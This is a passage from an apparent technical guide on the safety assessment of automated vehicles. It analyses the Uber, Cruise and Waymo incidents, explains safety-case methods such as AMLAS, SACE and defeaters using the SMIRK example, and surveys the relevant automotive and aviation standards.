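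The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory brake avoided a collision in 17 of them, because the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These are best-case results, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors. However, in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo of the same model also avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on priorities for braking commands, so that both systems could run together.

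That left the operator as the last protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings.

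Several steps of an assessment could have revealed these flaws. Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and the operators encountered them routinely, so the description of the operating domain should have included people crossing away from crosswalks. A hazard analysis of late brake commands would have identified the one-second delay. Checking the fallback would have required evidence that a lone operator responds in time.

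### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that moved the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi, which was empty, belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It ran her over, stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the causes and published a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the explanation lies in how the system was designed and how well it performed.

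The first of two separate failures was the collision itself. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths had become consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's own path, so it did not account for what would happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before contact and hit her at 30 km/h.

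To avoid the pedestrian, the robotaxi would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in its lane. According to Exponent's timings, the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, which left the robotaxi 2.1 seconds to start braking. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent says drivers usually take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a collision involving a pedestrian in the next lane should count as a warning, because nobody can predict where the person will end up.

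The second failure was that the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. When it registered an impact, its collision software used the latest tracking data to work out which side of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors it relied on then detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made after a frontal collision. It came to rest 1.78 seconds after contact and set off again 0.05 seconds later, reaching 12 km/h. It stopped again only because the pedestrian's body kept one wheel from turning like the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

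The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a suitable place to stop. Exponent counts the labelling error as a contributing factor, since with a correct map the car might have had no reason to move.

Exponent ruled out the failure to recognise a pedestrian as the cause of the dragging. After a collision, the system treated every object that was not a vehicle or similarly large as a possible person, which was a sensible precaution against wrong classifications. The designers took no such precaution with the location of the impact, so a single uncertain estimate of it decided whether the car stayed still or drove on. If the system had assumed a frontal collision whenever the location was in doubt, a mistake would usually have done no more than block a lane.

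Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving and they could not prevent the dragging. Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for them, and suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. In the recall, as quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as the car attempting to pull over when it should have stayed still.

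A team going through the design with guidewords could have asked what would happen if the collision software reported the wrong side. The car would drive on, possibly with someone in front of it or underneath, regardless of how the person got there. Reviewers of the fallback should also have listed situations in which the car must not start pulling over. The team could then have used a track test, with a dummy lying on the ground in front of the car, to check whether the software recognised those situations.

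### School buses, 2025 and 2026: a stop that ended too soon

Drivers in Texas must stop and remain stopped for a school bus that displays its stop signals while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not remain stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an evaluation after finding a media report of the incident. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

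Waymo updated the software and told NHTSA that it had finished on all affected cars on 17 November 2025. It filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles the following month, but the violations continued.

Investigators have published the most detail about one that took place in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

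1. An empty Waymo car approached a stopped bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The car's perception worked well enough for it to stop for the bus, although its need to ask a remote agent suggests that the software was unsure about the signals. The agent made the immediate error by answering wrongly, but the design allowed that single answer to end the stop. The car then passed the bus, as did five human drivers, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

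The fault in the other incidents is still unknown. The defect covered by the recall could cause cars to pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Because the cars reacted to the bus at first, the fault seems to lie in the decision to set off again. The remedy would depend on whether perception stopped detecting the stop arm, the planner applied the wrong rule, or an agent gave a wrong answer.

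On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a formal review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. The review will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March, but a car can illegally pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. The NTSB is also still investigating and has added an incident on 25 March to its inquiry. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA is also working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave.

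Violations continued after the update, so it did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced their rate even though most of them happened afterwards. Suppose the count covers three school months before the update and nine after it, with the same number of cars on the road. If the update had halved the rate of violations, 60% of them would still have happened after it. To judge an update, an assessor needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus.

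Remote assistance needs its own safety requirement, just as a detector does. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 loading school buses a week, its cars ask for help at one in ten, and agents wrongly answer "No" to one request in 100. If nothing else keeps the car in place, the fleet will illegally pass about one bus a week, even if its software makes no mistakes. The agent's check may also not be independent of the software. If the agent sees only the car's camera images, glare that hides the bus's signals from the software may hide them from the agent too.

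An assessor could have found this weakness by treating the agent as part of the control loop and asking what would happen if the agent answered wrongly. In a simulator, engineers can send the car a false "No" and check whether it stays put while the stop arm is out. But if the repair prevents agents from overruling the car at all, a false detection of a stop arm could leave the car blocking the road until someone arrives.

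### What the cases have in common

| | Tempe | San Francisco | Austin, 12 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial error | Kept changing the pedestrian's classification | Lost track of the pedestrian and misjudged her position | Apparently unsure about the bus's signals |
| What the design did with it | Discarded her past positions, then delayed braking | Pulled over instead of staying still | Let one wrong answer end the stop |
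| Why the human backup failed | Was not watching and got an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact | Connected after the car had started to move | Gave the wrong answer |
| Assessment step that could have shown it | Hazard analysis of late braking; check of the operator as a fallback | Guidewords for the collision software; check of when pulling over is unsafe | Analysis and testing of wrong answers from remote staff |
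| State of the evidence | Final report by an independent agency | Analysis commissioned by the company, partly blacked out | Preliminary findings |

In all three cases, the car had detected the person or the bus in time to respond more safely. Uber's car detected the woman more than four seconds before it recognised an emergency, Cruise's car had already stopped before it dragged the pedestrian, and Waymo's car had stopped for the bus. A more accurate detector would have made these events less likely, but each design also had a rule that made the car act dangerously, or fail to act, when it was uncertain.

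Those rules probably had a similar purpose. Uber delayed braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. Pulling over gets a robotaxi out of traffic, and an answer from a remote operator lets a car continue after an unnecessary stop. An assessor should therefore ask what any rule that suppresses, shortens or overrides a stop would do if the original reason for stopping was correct.

The human backups failed for different reasons, so no single improvement would have fixed them all. Exponent cites research in which most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead. An alarm at the start of Uber's one-second delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, might have come too late even for an attentive operator who had not noticed the woman. In San Francisco, the car would have had to wait for its remote staff to respond. The remote staff in Austin did respond while the car waited, but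 they gave it the wrong answer.

### The risk of hindsight

Knowing the outcome makes a flaw look easier to find than it was. An investigator traces back the one sequence of events that happened, while an assessor working before the accident has a long list of possible sequences, most of which will never happen. The analysis at Continental mentioned earlier produced 129 unsafe scenarios for a single vehicle, and a team has to decide which of them warrant a design change.

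Koopman reports that Cruise's staff reacted to the San Francisco crash with terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". Few teams would have written down the exact sequence in advance. But a team could have asked, without predicting a hit-and-run driver, what the car would do if it misjudged the location of a collision. A team could also have expected map errors in general, but it would have struggled to foresee that the wrongly labelled map edge would matter only after a misjudged collision.

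The flaws in Uber's design were easier to see beforehand. Its engineers had deliberately introduced the braking delay and switched off the factory brake, so both decisions could have been reviewed. Their concern about needless braking was still reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those rear-end crashes to false alarms, but they show why a team might have worried more about braking too often than too late.

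Simulations run after an accident can also make prevention look easy. When Uber replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with its revised software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The developers already knew which crash the software had to handle, so the replay shows that they fixed this case but doesn't show whether the software would prevent other crashes. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, well below the speed in Tempe.

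Accidents are also a biased sample of design decisions, because investigators study cases in which a protection failed and rarely those in which a similar rule prevented a collision. Three cases therefore cannot show how often a pull-over manoeuvre or a remote answer does more harm than good. To estimate that, an assessor needs records of every time the rule was applied, including the uneventful ones.

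A fairer way to test whether an assessment would have found a flaw is to find assessors who don't know what happened and give them documents from before the accident, mixed with documents from systems that had no accident. Their reports should be judged on whether they mention the flaw and how highly they rank it. If the assessors listed Cruise's pull-over rule as one of 200 equally weighted concerns, they would have found the flaw, but the developer might still have had no reason to fix it first.

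## Building the safety case and judging it

By this point, an assessor may have hundreds of documents on hazards, design decisions and tests. A safety case connects them in a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 500". Evidence consists of facts, such as test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects the two. The argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim above it. Many developers diagram these elements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also has symbols for assumptions and context.

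A small case for the car that brakes for pedestrians might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian braking is acceptably safe in the operating domain | Claims 2, 3 and 4, which cover the hazards found in the analysis |
| 2 | The car fails to brake for at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 | Calculation from claims 2a, 2b and 2c |
| 2a | The learned detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 500 | 1,500 representative encounters without a miss |
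| 2b | The radar misses at most 4% of the people the detector misses | 74 people missed by the detector, all found by the radar |
| 2c | The controller or brakes fail in at most 1 encounter in 100,000 | Hardware failure analysis and fault injection |
| 3 | The car brakes hard for nothing at most once in 100,000 km | 300,000 km of driving without such an event |
| 4 | Outside the operating domain, the function switches off and warns the driver | Tests of the speed limit and the rain sensor |

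The calculation for claim 2 is

0.002 × 0.04 + 0.00001 = 0.00009

which is just below the limit of 0.0001. It doesn't assume that the channels fail independently, because the 4% applies only to people the detector has already missed.

An assessor can still question this argument. At one miss in 500, ordinary driving would take about 37,000 encounters to produce 74 misses, so suppose the engineers collected the misses in darkness and rain instead. The 4% figure then holds for daylight only if the radar finds people missed in daylight as well as it finds those missed in darkness and rain. Also, each of the two test results holds with 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold may be as low as 90%.

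Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates at the safety consultancy Adelard, call a statement that justifies such a step a "side claim". "The radar does as well in daylight" is a side claim. They acknowledge that authors often leave side claims out of an outline to keep it short, but authors must state and justify them in a real case. They also allow only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague term precise, replacing a claim with an equivalent one, calculating a value, and citing evidence directly. Going from "acceptably safe" to "1 in 10,000" makes a vague term precise, so authors must explain who chose that number and why.

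### AMLAS for the learned component

A test result alone does not establish claim 2a. The assessor also needs to know whether the test data represented the operating domain and whether the tested network is the one in the car. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building this part of the case. Each of its six stages ends with an argument pattern, a partly written argument with blanks for the component's details. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stages with a camera-based stop sign detector.

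1. Scope: engineers describe the component, its surroundings and the requirements that the system places on it. The detector has to find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres.
2. Requirements: engineers translate these into terms that suit a model. The detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to signs. Experts or simulations check that the translation preserves the original intent.
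3. Data: the team collects separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification, and checks that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs not used on British roads. It also adds synthetic images because heavy rain is too rare in the recordings.
4. Learning: developers train several candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and select the model with the best balance between misses and false detections.
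5. Verification: testers use data that had no influence on training, with extra images of difficult cases such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests, but do not yet scale to many of the large networks that industry uses.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model on its real hardware and test it again. In the example, the car's software library stores the network's weights less precisely than the development library, which may make the detector worse.

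The second stage needs the closest scrutiny. Mean average precision combines missed, false and misplaced signs in one number, so a score of 0.90 does not by itself show that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to justify the threshold against all three original requirements. The limit on false detections is acceptable only if a later component filters most of them out, because false detections in 1% of frames would still produce hundreds of false stop signs an hour.

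The fifth stage includes additional difficult images, so it cannot provide a number like the one in claim 2a unless the team weights the results or adds a separate representative sample.

### SACE for the whole system

AMLAS assumes that the system's engineers have given the component the right requirements. Its companion, SACE, helps them justify those requirements. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages, shown here with examples for the braking car.

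| Stage | What engineers have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The description of the operating domain is detailed enough | It lists children separately from adults |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | They have examined every decision the system makes | A person is in the path and the car keeps its speed |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Rules for the whole vehicle deal with each scenario | After a radar failure, the function works only at low speed |
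| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements on the parts preserve the intent of those on the vehicle | The detector may miss 1 pedestrian in 500 |
| 5. Design | The architecture allows the parts to meet their requirements | Either channel can trigger the brakes |
| 6. Hazardous failures | They have found and handled dangers that the design itself creates | The detector reports a wrong but believable distance |
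| 7. Operation outside the domain | The system notices that it is leaving the domain and stays safe | Rain turns to sleet and then to snow |
| 8. Verification | Tests or proofs support each requirement | Track tests measure the brake delay |

In the second stage, engineers list, for each decision, what is really there, what the system believes is there and what it could do. If a person is in the path but the car believes the road is clear and carries on, it hits them. If the road is clear but the car believes someone is there and brakes, the car behind may hit it. Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief out of the final description of a hazardous scenario because it is only a possible cause. The engineers then have to deal with the car failing to slow down for a person, whatever the reason.

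The seventh stage often relies on indirect measurements. For example, a car may not measure rainfall directly, but its wipers switch to rapid mode at a known intensity. Engineers can use this change as the boundary if it happens before the rain exceeds the permitted limit. Handing control to a person at such a boundary is a weak fallback. Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers have taken around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over.

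The two methods join in SACE's fourth stage. Engineers pass requirements down from the vehicle to its subsystems and parts, and when a requirement applies to a learned component, they can continue with AMLAS. The finished AMLAS argument then supports that requirement in the case for the whole system. In the small case above, the methods join at claim 2a, where engineers use SACE to argue that one miss in 500 is good enough and AMLAS to argue that the detector achieves it.

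An assessor should check that the system and component parts of the safety case use the same operating domain, the same definition of a miss and the same boundary around the component. If the system's engineers count missed people but the detector's developers count missed frames, the overall case can be wrong even when each part is correct.

SACE leaves it to others to define "sufficiently safe" and to assure safety once the system is in service. Its activities end before then, although its top claim covers the system's entire operational life.

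### Arguing that the monitor works

Suppose the developers of the braking car add a runtime monitor. In the Adelard template, a monitor has an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, along with recovery actions. The environmental guard could check that speed, rain and light are within the operating domain. The health guard could check that sharp camera images keep arriving, and the behaviour guard could compare the detector's list of people with the radar's. The recovery action might be to warn the driver and brake using the radar's data alone.

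A side claim must justify that the guards together are sufficient. An assessor can test it by looking for a dangerous situation that none of the three would catch. For example, a person in a dark coat may step out from beside a metal barrier on a clear night, while the camera is working perfectly. If both the detector and the radar miss her, none of the guards reacts.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test run in which the car hit a dummy and the monitor did not react. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim, such as the fact that every test of the behaviour guard used a stationary dummy. The people building a safety case write defeaters into it, then answer them with new evidence or change the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops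 at which government and outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates.

### How an assessor attacks a case

Few safety cases are public in enough detail for outsiders to test them. One is for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that exists only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built the safety case using the AMLAS method, independently of the method's developers, and released the software, data and argument. SMIRK brakes if the radar predicts a collision within four seconds and a neural network recognises a pedestrian in the camera image. Its operating domain is deliberately easy, with country roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

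The network found 99.86% of the pedestrians in the internal test, but an assessor should look at where the misses were. Of its 191 misses, 169 were among the 778 images with a partly hidden person, a miss rate of 22%. All but 18 of the 191 misses were within 50 metres, so the miss rate for partly hidden people at that distance was about 20% or more. The requirement allows 7% within 50 metres, and it counted as met because the average over all images in that range was 0.28%. Borg and colleagues mention the exception for hidden people but still treat the results as support for the requirement that the component work in every situation in the operating domain.

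Another requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses the pedestrian at most once. The team mistakenly checked this against a limit of 3% bad sequences instead of 1%, but the mistake is harmless because only 239 of 101,564 sequences (0.24%) had more than one miss. If the misses had been independent, there would have been about 4 such sequences, so the misses cluster strongly.

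Some of the evidence has little bearing on its claim. SMIRK must not brake for something that merely resembles a pedestrian, such as an animal or a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues tested this with plain spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. A second network, which filters out unfamiliar images, rejected all of these shapes, and without it the system would have exceeded its limit on false detections. These results don't show that the system would ignore a deer. The team names the limited value of such simulated counterexamples as one of its main lessons.

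The data also leave parts of the operating domain uncovered. The training images show only three pedestrian figures, all adults, and the simulated car was stationary in every recording, although SMIRK has to work at up to 70 km/h. The later system tests used a moving car. They covered 38 of the 2,754 possible combinations of conditions, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, plus slightly altered copies of those 38. These tests could still miss problems that arise only when three conditions occur together.

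The assessor must also look for assumptions and hazards that the case leaves out. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright people, so nobody has argued that it would stop for someone who has fallen in the road. Its camera network examines an image only after the radar has detected something, so even a perfect argument for the network would not cover people the radar misses.

The team warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle, so these weaknesses endanger no one. Outsiders can find them because the team published its requirements and results in detail.

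Reviewers miss faults too, and the SMIRK team tried to estimate how many. Its reviewers first read the requirements separately and then compared findings. The requirements to recognise people of any size and appearance came out of this review. The team then used capture-recapture, a technique that estimates the number of remaining faults from the overlap between reviewers. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults and another 10, and 6 are the same. The estimated total is

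12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers have found 16 faults, so about 4 remain. This estimate is too low if some faults are hard for every reviewer to see, just as two detectors may miss the same people. An assessor can check the reviewers more directly by planting known faults in a copy of the safety case and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Criticisms of safety cases

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists four published criticisms of assurance cases: the people who write them get too little guidance on building good arguments, the cases tend to suffer from confirmation bias, their value depends on the regulatory culture, and they deal poorly with uncertainty.

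Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Her concern is supported by the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, when a fire on board killed all 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, so the case became a paperwork exercise.

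Defeaters are one reply to this criticism. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case to refute the claim. Both help only if the person looking for objections is free to find serious ones, because a developer can list weak objections and answer them. An assessor should therefore ask who wrote the defeaters and whether any led to a change in the design.

Methods such as AMLAS and SACE address the complaint about missing guidance, but they may increase the paperwork. AMLAS prescribed 34 documents and other items for SMIRK's learned component, and Borg and colleagues note that even a minimal operating domain led to a large safety case. A team can also fill in an argument pattern without thinking. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous, and Bloomfield and colleagues intend their templates to support the user's own reasoning.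 SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) avoids this problem by giving guidance that is not tied to any argument structure.

The replies on uncertainty and regulation are weaker. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence in a case as a research topic. In many situations, people judge whether the remaining doubts matter. No notation can replace an assessor with the competence and authority to reject a case.

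Safety cases still have strong support. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes NASA researchers who consider them the most suitable way to present arguments and evidence for increasingly autonomous systems. Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alarm and to software that recommends sepsis treatment, as well as to SMIRK. These studies show that the method is usable, but they do not measure whether it makes the products safer. The best argument for safety cases is the more modest one that, without an explicit claim, an assessor would have had nothing to compare SMIRK's test with and could more easily have overlooked the gap between an animal and a plastic-looking cube.

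### What outsiders can check

Companies rarely publish as much as the SMIRK team did. Aurora, which operates driverless lorries in Texas, announced in 2025 that it had completed its safety case before driving without people on board. It has published the framework of claims behind the case, but not the full evidence. Waymo publishes crash data, which let outsiders check past results but not the reasoning behind its next software release.

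| What a company publishes | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Framework of claims | Whether there is a claim for a known hazard | Whether the evidence supports it |
| Statement by an auditor | Who examined the case, and against which criteria | The evidence, and objections the auditor withdrew |
| Crash data | How earlier versions performed | Whether the argument covers the next version |
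| Full case with data and software | Calculations, test results and gaps in the data | Whether a simulation matches real roads |

An audit can partly make up for secrecy, since an auditor can read confidential test reports. Its value depends on what the auditor examined, because confirming that a company has a process for writing safety cases is much easier than confirming that its detector misses at most one pedestrian in 500. A useful public summary would therefore list the claims the auditor tested, the software version and any unresolved objections.

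### Keeping the case valid in service

A safety case can be sound when the assessor accepts it and become wrong later. Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance during operation with its requirements, so that the system can switch to a safer mode. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that call the requirements into question. For example, when hospitals began using a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, its developers discovered a hazard missing from the original analysis. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

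An in-service indicator is a measurement that tests a particular claim or assumption, with a limit set in advance. The safety-case standard UL 4600 also calls for such indicators. The braking car's could include these:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 person in 500 | People found only by the radar | The rate exceeds 1 in 500 |
| The two channels rarely miss the same person | People who first appear in both channels less than 10 metres away on an open road | There is any such case |
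| 1% of encounters are on unlit roads | Actual share of such encounters | It exceeds 2% |
| The brakes respond within 0.3 seconds | Measured delay | Any delay is longer |
| The function switches off in heavy rain | Time it stays on with the wipers in rapid mode | It stays on for more than a few seconds |

Indicators for individual parts can give a warning long before accidents do. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 pedestrians a day and each rate in the safety case is exactly at its limit. The detector would miss about 14 pedestrians a week, and the radar would reveal most of these misses. If the detector's miss rate doubled, there would be about 28 misses a week, a count that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks if the rate hadn't changed. Failures to brake would rise from about 0.7 to at most 1.4 a week, a change that could take months to notice.

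Retraining the detector immediately makes part of the safety case out of date. The results from the 1,500 encounters behind claim 2a apply only to the old model, so the team has to run the new one on those encounters and add fresh ones that had no influence on its training. Claim 2b also needs new evidence, which is easier to overlook because the radar hasn't changed. The claim is based on 74 people the old detector missed, but the new detector may miss different people, whom the radar may find less reliably. The team therefore has to collect new misses. It also has to recheck false alarms, processing time and any monitor designed around the old model's weaknesses. Paterson and colleagues want developers to repeat the deployment stage of AMLAS for every update.

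The analysis of the brakes in claim 2c can stay as it is if the detector's messages to the controller keep the same format, timing and meaning. The list of hazards can stay too, unless the new model adds a function or a new hazard has emerged in service. A good safety case makes these decisions quicker because it links each result to the claims that depend on it.

This works only if the developer knows that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of large AI models may update them without notice, so a system's owner can't assume that the assessed version is still in use. If a vehicle relies on such a model, its safety case should specify the exact version, and the vehicle should block any other version until the team has updated the case.

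## Which standards and laws apply and what they ask

Laws set some of the targets in a safety case, and standards shape most of the methods. A law binds anyone who sells or operates the vehicle in a country. A standard is a published agreement among specialists, and it becomes binding when a law, a regulator or a contract refers to it. A manufacturer that departs from a voluntary standard may still have to defend its own method to an authority or, after an accident, to a court.

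No single standard covers a whole vehicle with learned components. The developer of a self-driving car usually combines ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and ISO/PAS 8800 for the learned components, then uses ISO/TS 5083 or UL 4600 to organise the evidence for the whole system. An aircraft developer starts with ARP4754B and ARP4761A and must agree with the aviation authority on how to treat the learned components. For a robot or machine without a standard of its own, developers usually start with IEC 61508.

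| Standard | What it covers | What it demands of the architecture | Learned components | Edition or stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in car electronics and software | Integrity levels, independence of redundant parts, limits on hardware failures | No specific methods | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse in cars | Changes to the design or operating domain until the remaining risk is acceptable | Brief guidance in an annex | First edition, 2022 |
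| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in cars | Protective measures around the component, such as monitors and redundancy | Its whole subject | Interim specification, 2024 |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving systems as a whole | Safety by design, then testing and monitoring in service | One part of the system among others | Technical specification, 2025 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | No fixed design, but an argument for whichever design the developer chose | Questions on data, training and changes | Third edition, 2023 |
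| ARP4754B | Development of aircraft and their systems | Development levels that take account of redundancy and independence | No specific methods | 2023 |
| ARP4761A | Safety assessment of aircraft | Analysis of failure combinations and common causes | No specific methods | 2023 |
| EASA's AI guidance | Learned components in European aviation | A defined operating domain, monitoring and human oversight | Its whole subject | Second issue, 2024; formal proposal, 2025 |
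| ASTM F3269 | Runtime assurance in aircraft | A trusted monitor, switch and fallback around a complex function | Allowed as the untrusted function | Revised 2021 |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development of learned components for aviation | Requirements passed from the system to the component | Its whole subject | Still a draft in 2025 |
| IEC 61508 | Safety functions in industry | Redundancy according to SIL and the share of failures that are safe or detected | Almost nothing | Second edition, 2010 |
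| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions of any industry | Supervision of AI by conventional parts | Its whole subject, as guidance only | 2024; successor still a draft in 2025 |

Publishers revise these documents, so a contract should name the edition, and a developer should check whether a draft has become final before relying on it.

### Cars

ISO 26262 gives the most precise numbers, but only for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware failures must cause fewer than one violation of a safety goal per 100 million hours on average. At ASIL C the limit is one per 10 million hours, which is also the recommended limit for ASIL B.

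These limits do not apply to a detector's misses. Suppose the braking car meets a pedestrian in its path once in 10 hours, and its detector and radar together miss 8 people in 100,000, the rate accepted in the small safety case. The car then fails to brake about once in 125,000 hours. That is 80 times the ASIL B limit for hardware failures, yet the car can still meet the limit because these misses happen without any hardware fault.

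ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise without a fault, such as when a working perception system misses an object. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are known and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. They change the design to address the known dangerous situations, then gather evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough. The standard leaves the developer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers can follow it with different targets.

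ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to apply the two car standards to a learned component. Engineers derive the component's safety requirements from the system, specify the data, select protective measures, build a safety argument and plan monitoring after release. The result resembles an AMLAS argument, but engineers also connect it to the two standards. A PAS (publicly available specification) is an interim document, which ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

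ISO/TS 5083 applies to the complete driving system. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it covers Level 3 features, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4 features, which need no one to take over within their operating domain. It includes trucks and buses but not motorcycles. It exempts systems that were in operation or development before it was published, which may include many robotaxis now on the road. An assessor can still use it to look for gaps in an older system.

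UL 4600 lists many points that a safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular design, so a car controlled by one end-to-end model could conform if its developer can argue convincingly that the car is safe. This makes the standard adaptable, but its value depends heavily on how strict the assessor is.

### Aircraft

In aviation, engineers use ARP4761A to find out how severe each failure would be and ARP4754B to assign development levels. They then develop the software under a separate standard, DO-178C, which does not suit learned components. For critical software, DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to requirements and to show that their tests have exercised all of the code. A neural network repeats the same few calculations for every image, so a single test image may exercise nearly every line. Full code coverage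 is therefore no evidence that the network recognises signs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap, in which developers specify the operating domain, manage the training data, and show how well performance on test data carries over to new data. The agency distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that works in a team with them, and AI that acts largely on its own. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two groups. Pai's taxiing aircraft would probably be in the first group if it only warns the crew, and in a higher one if it brakes by itself. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a formal version of its guidance.

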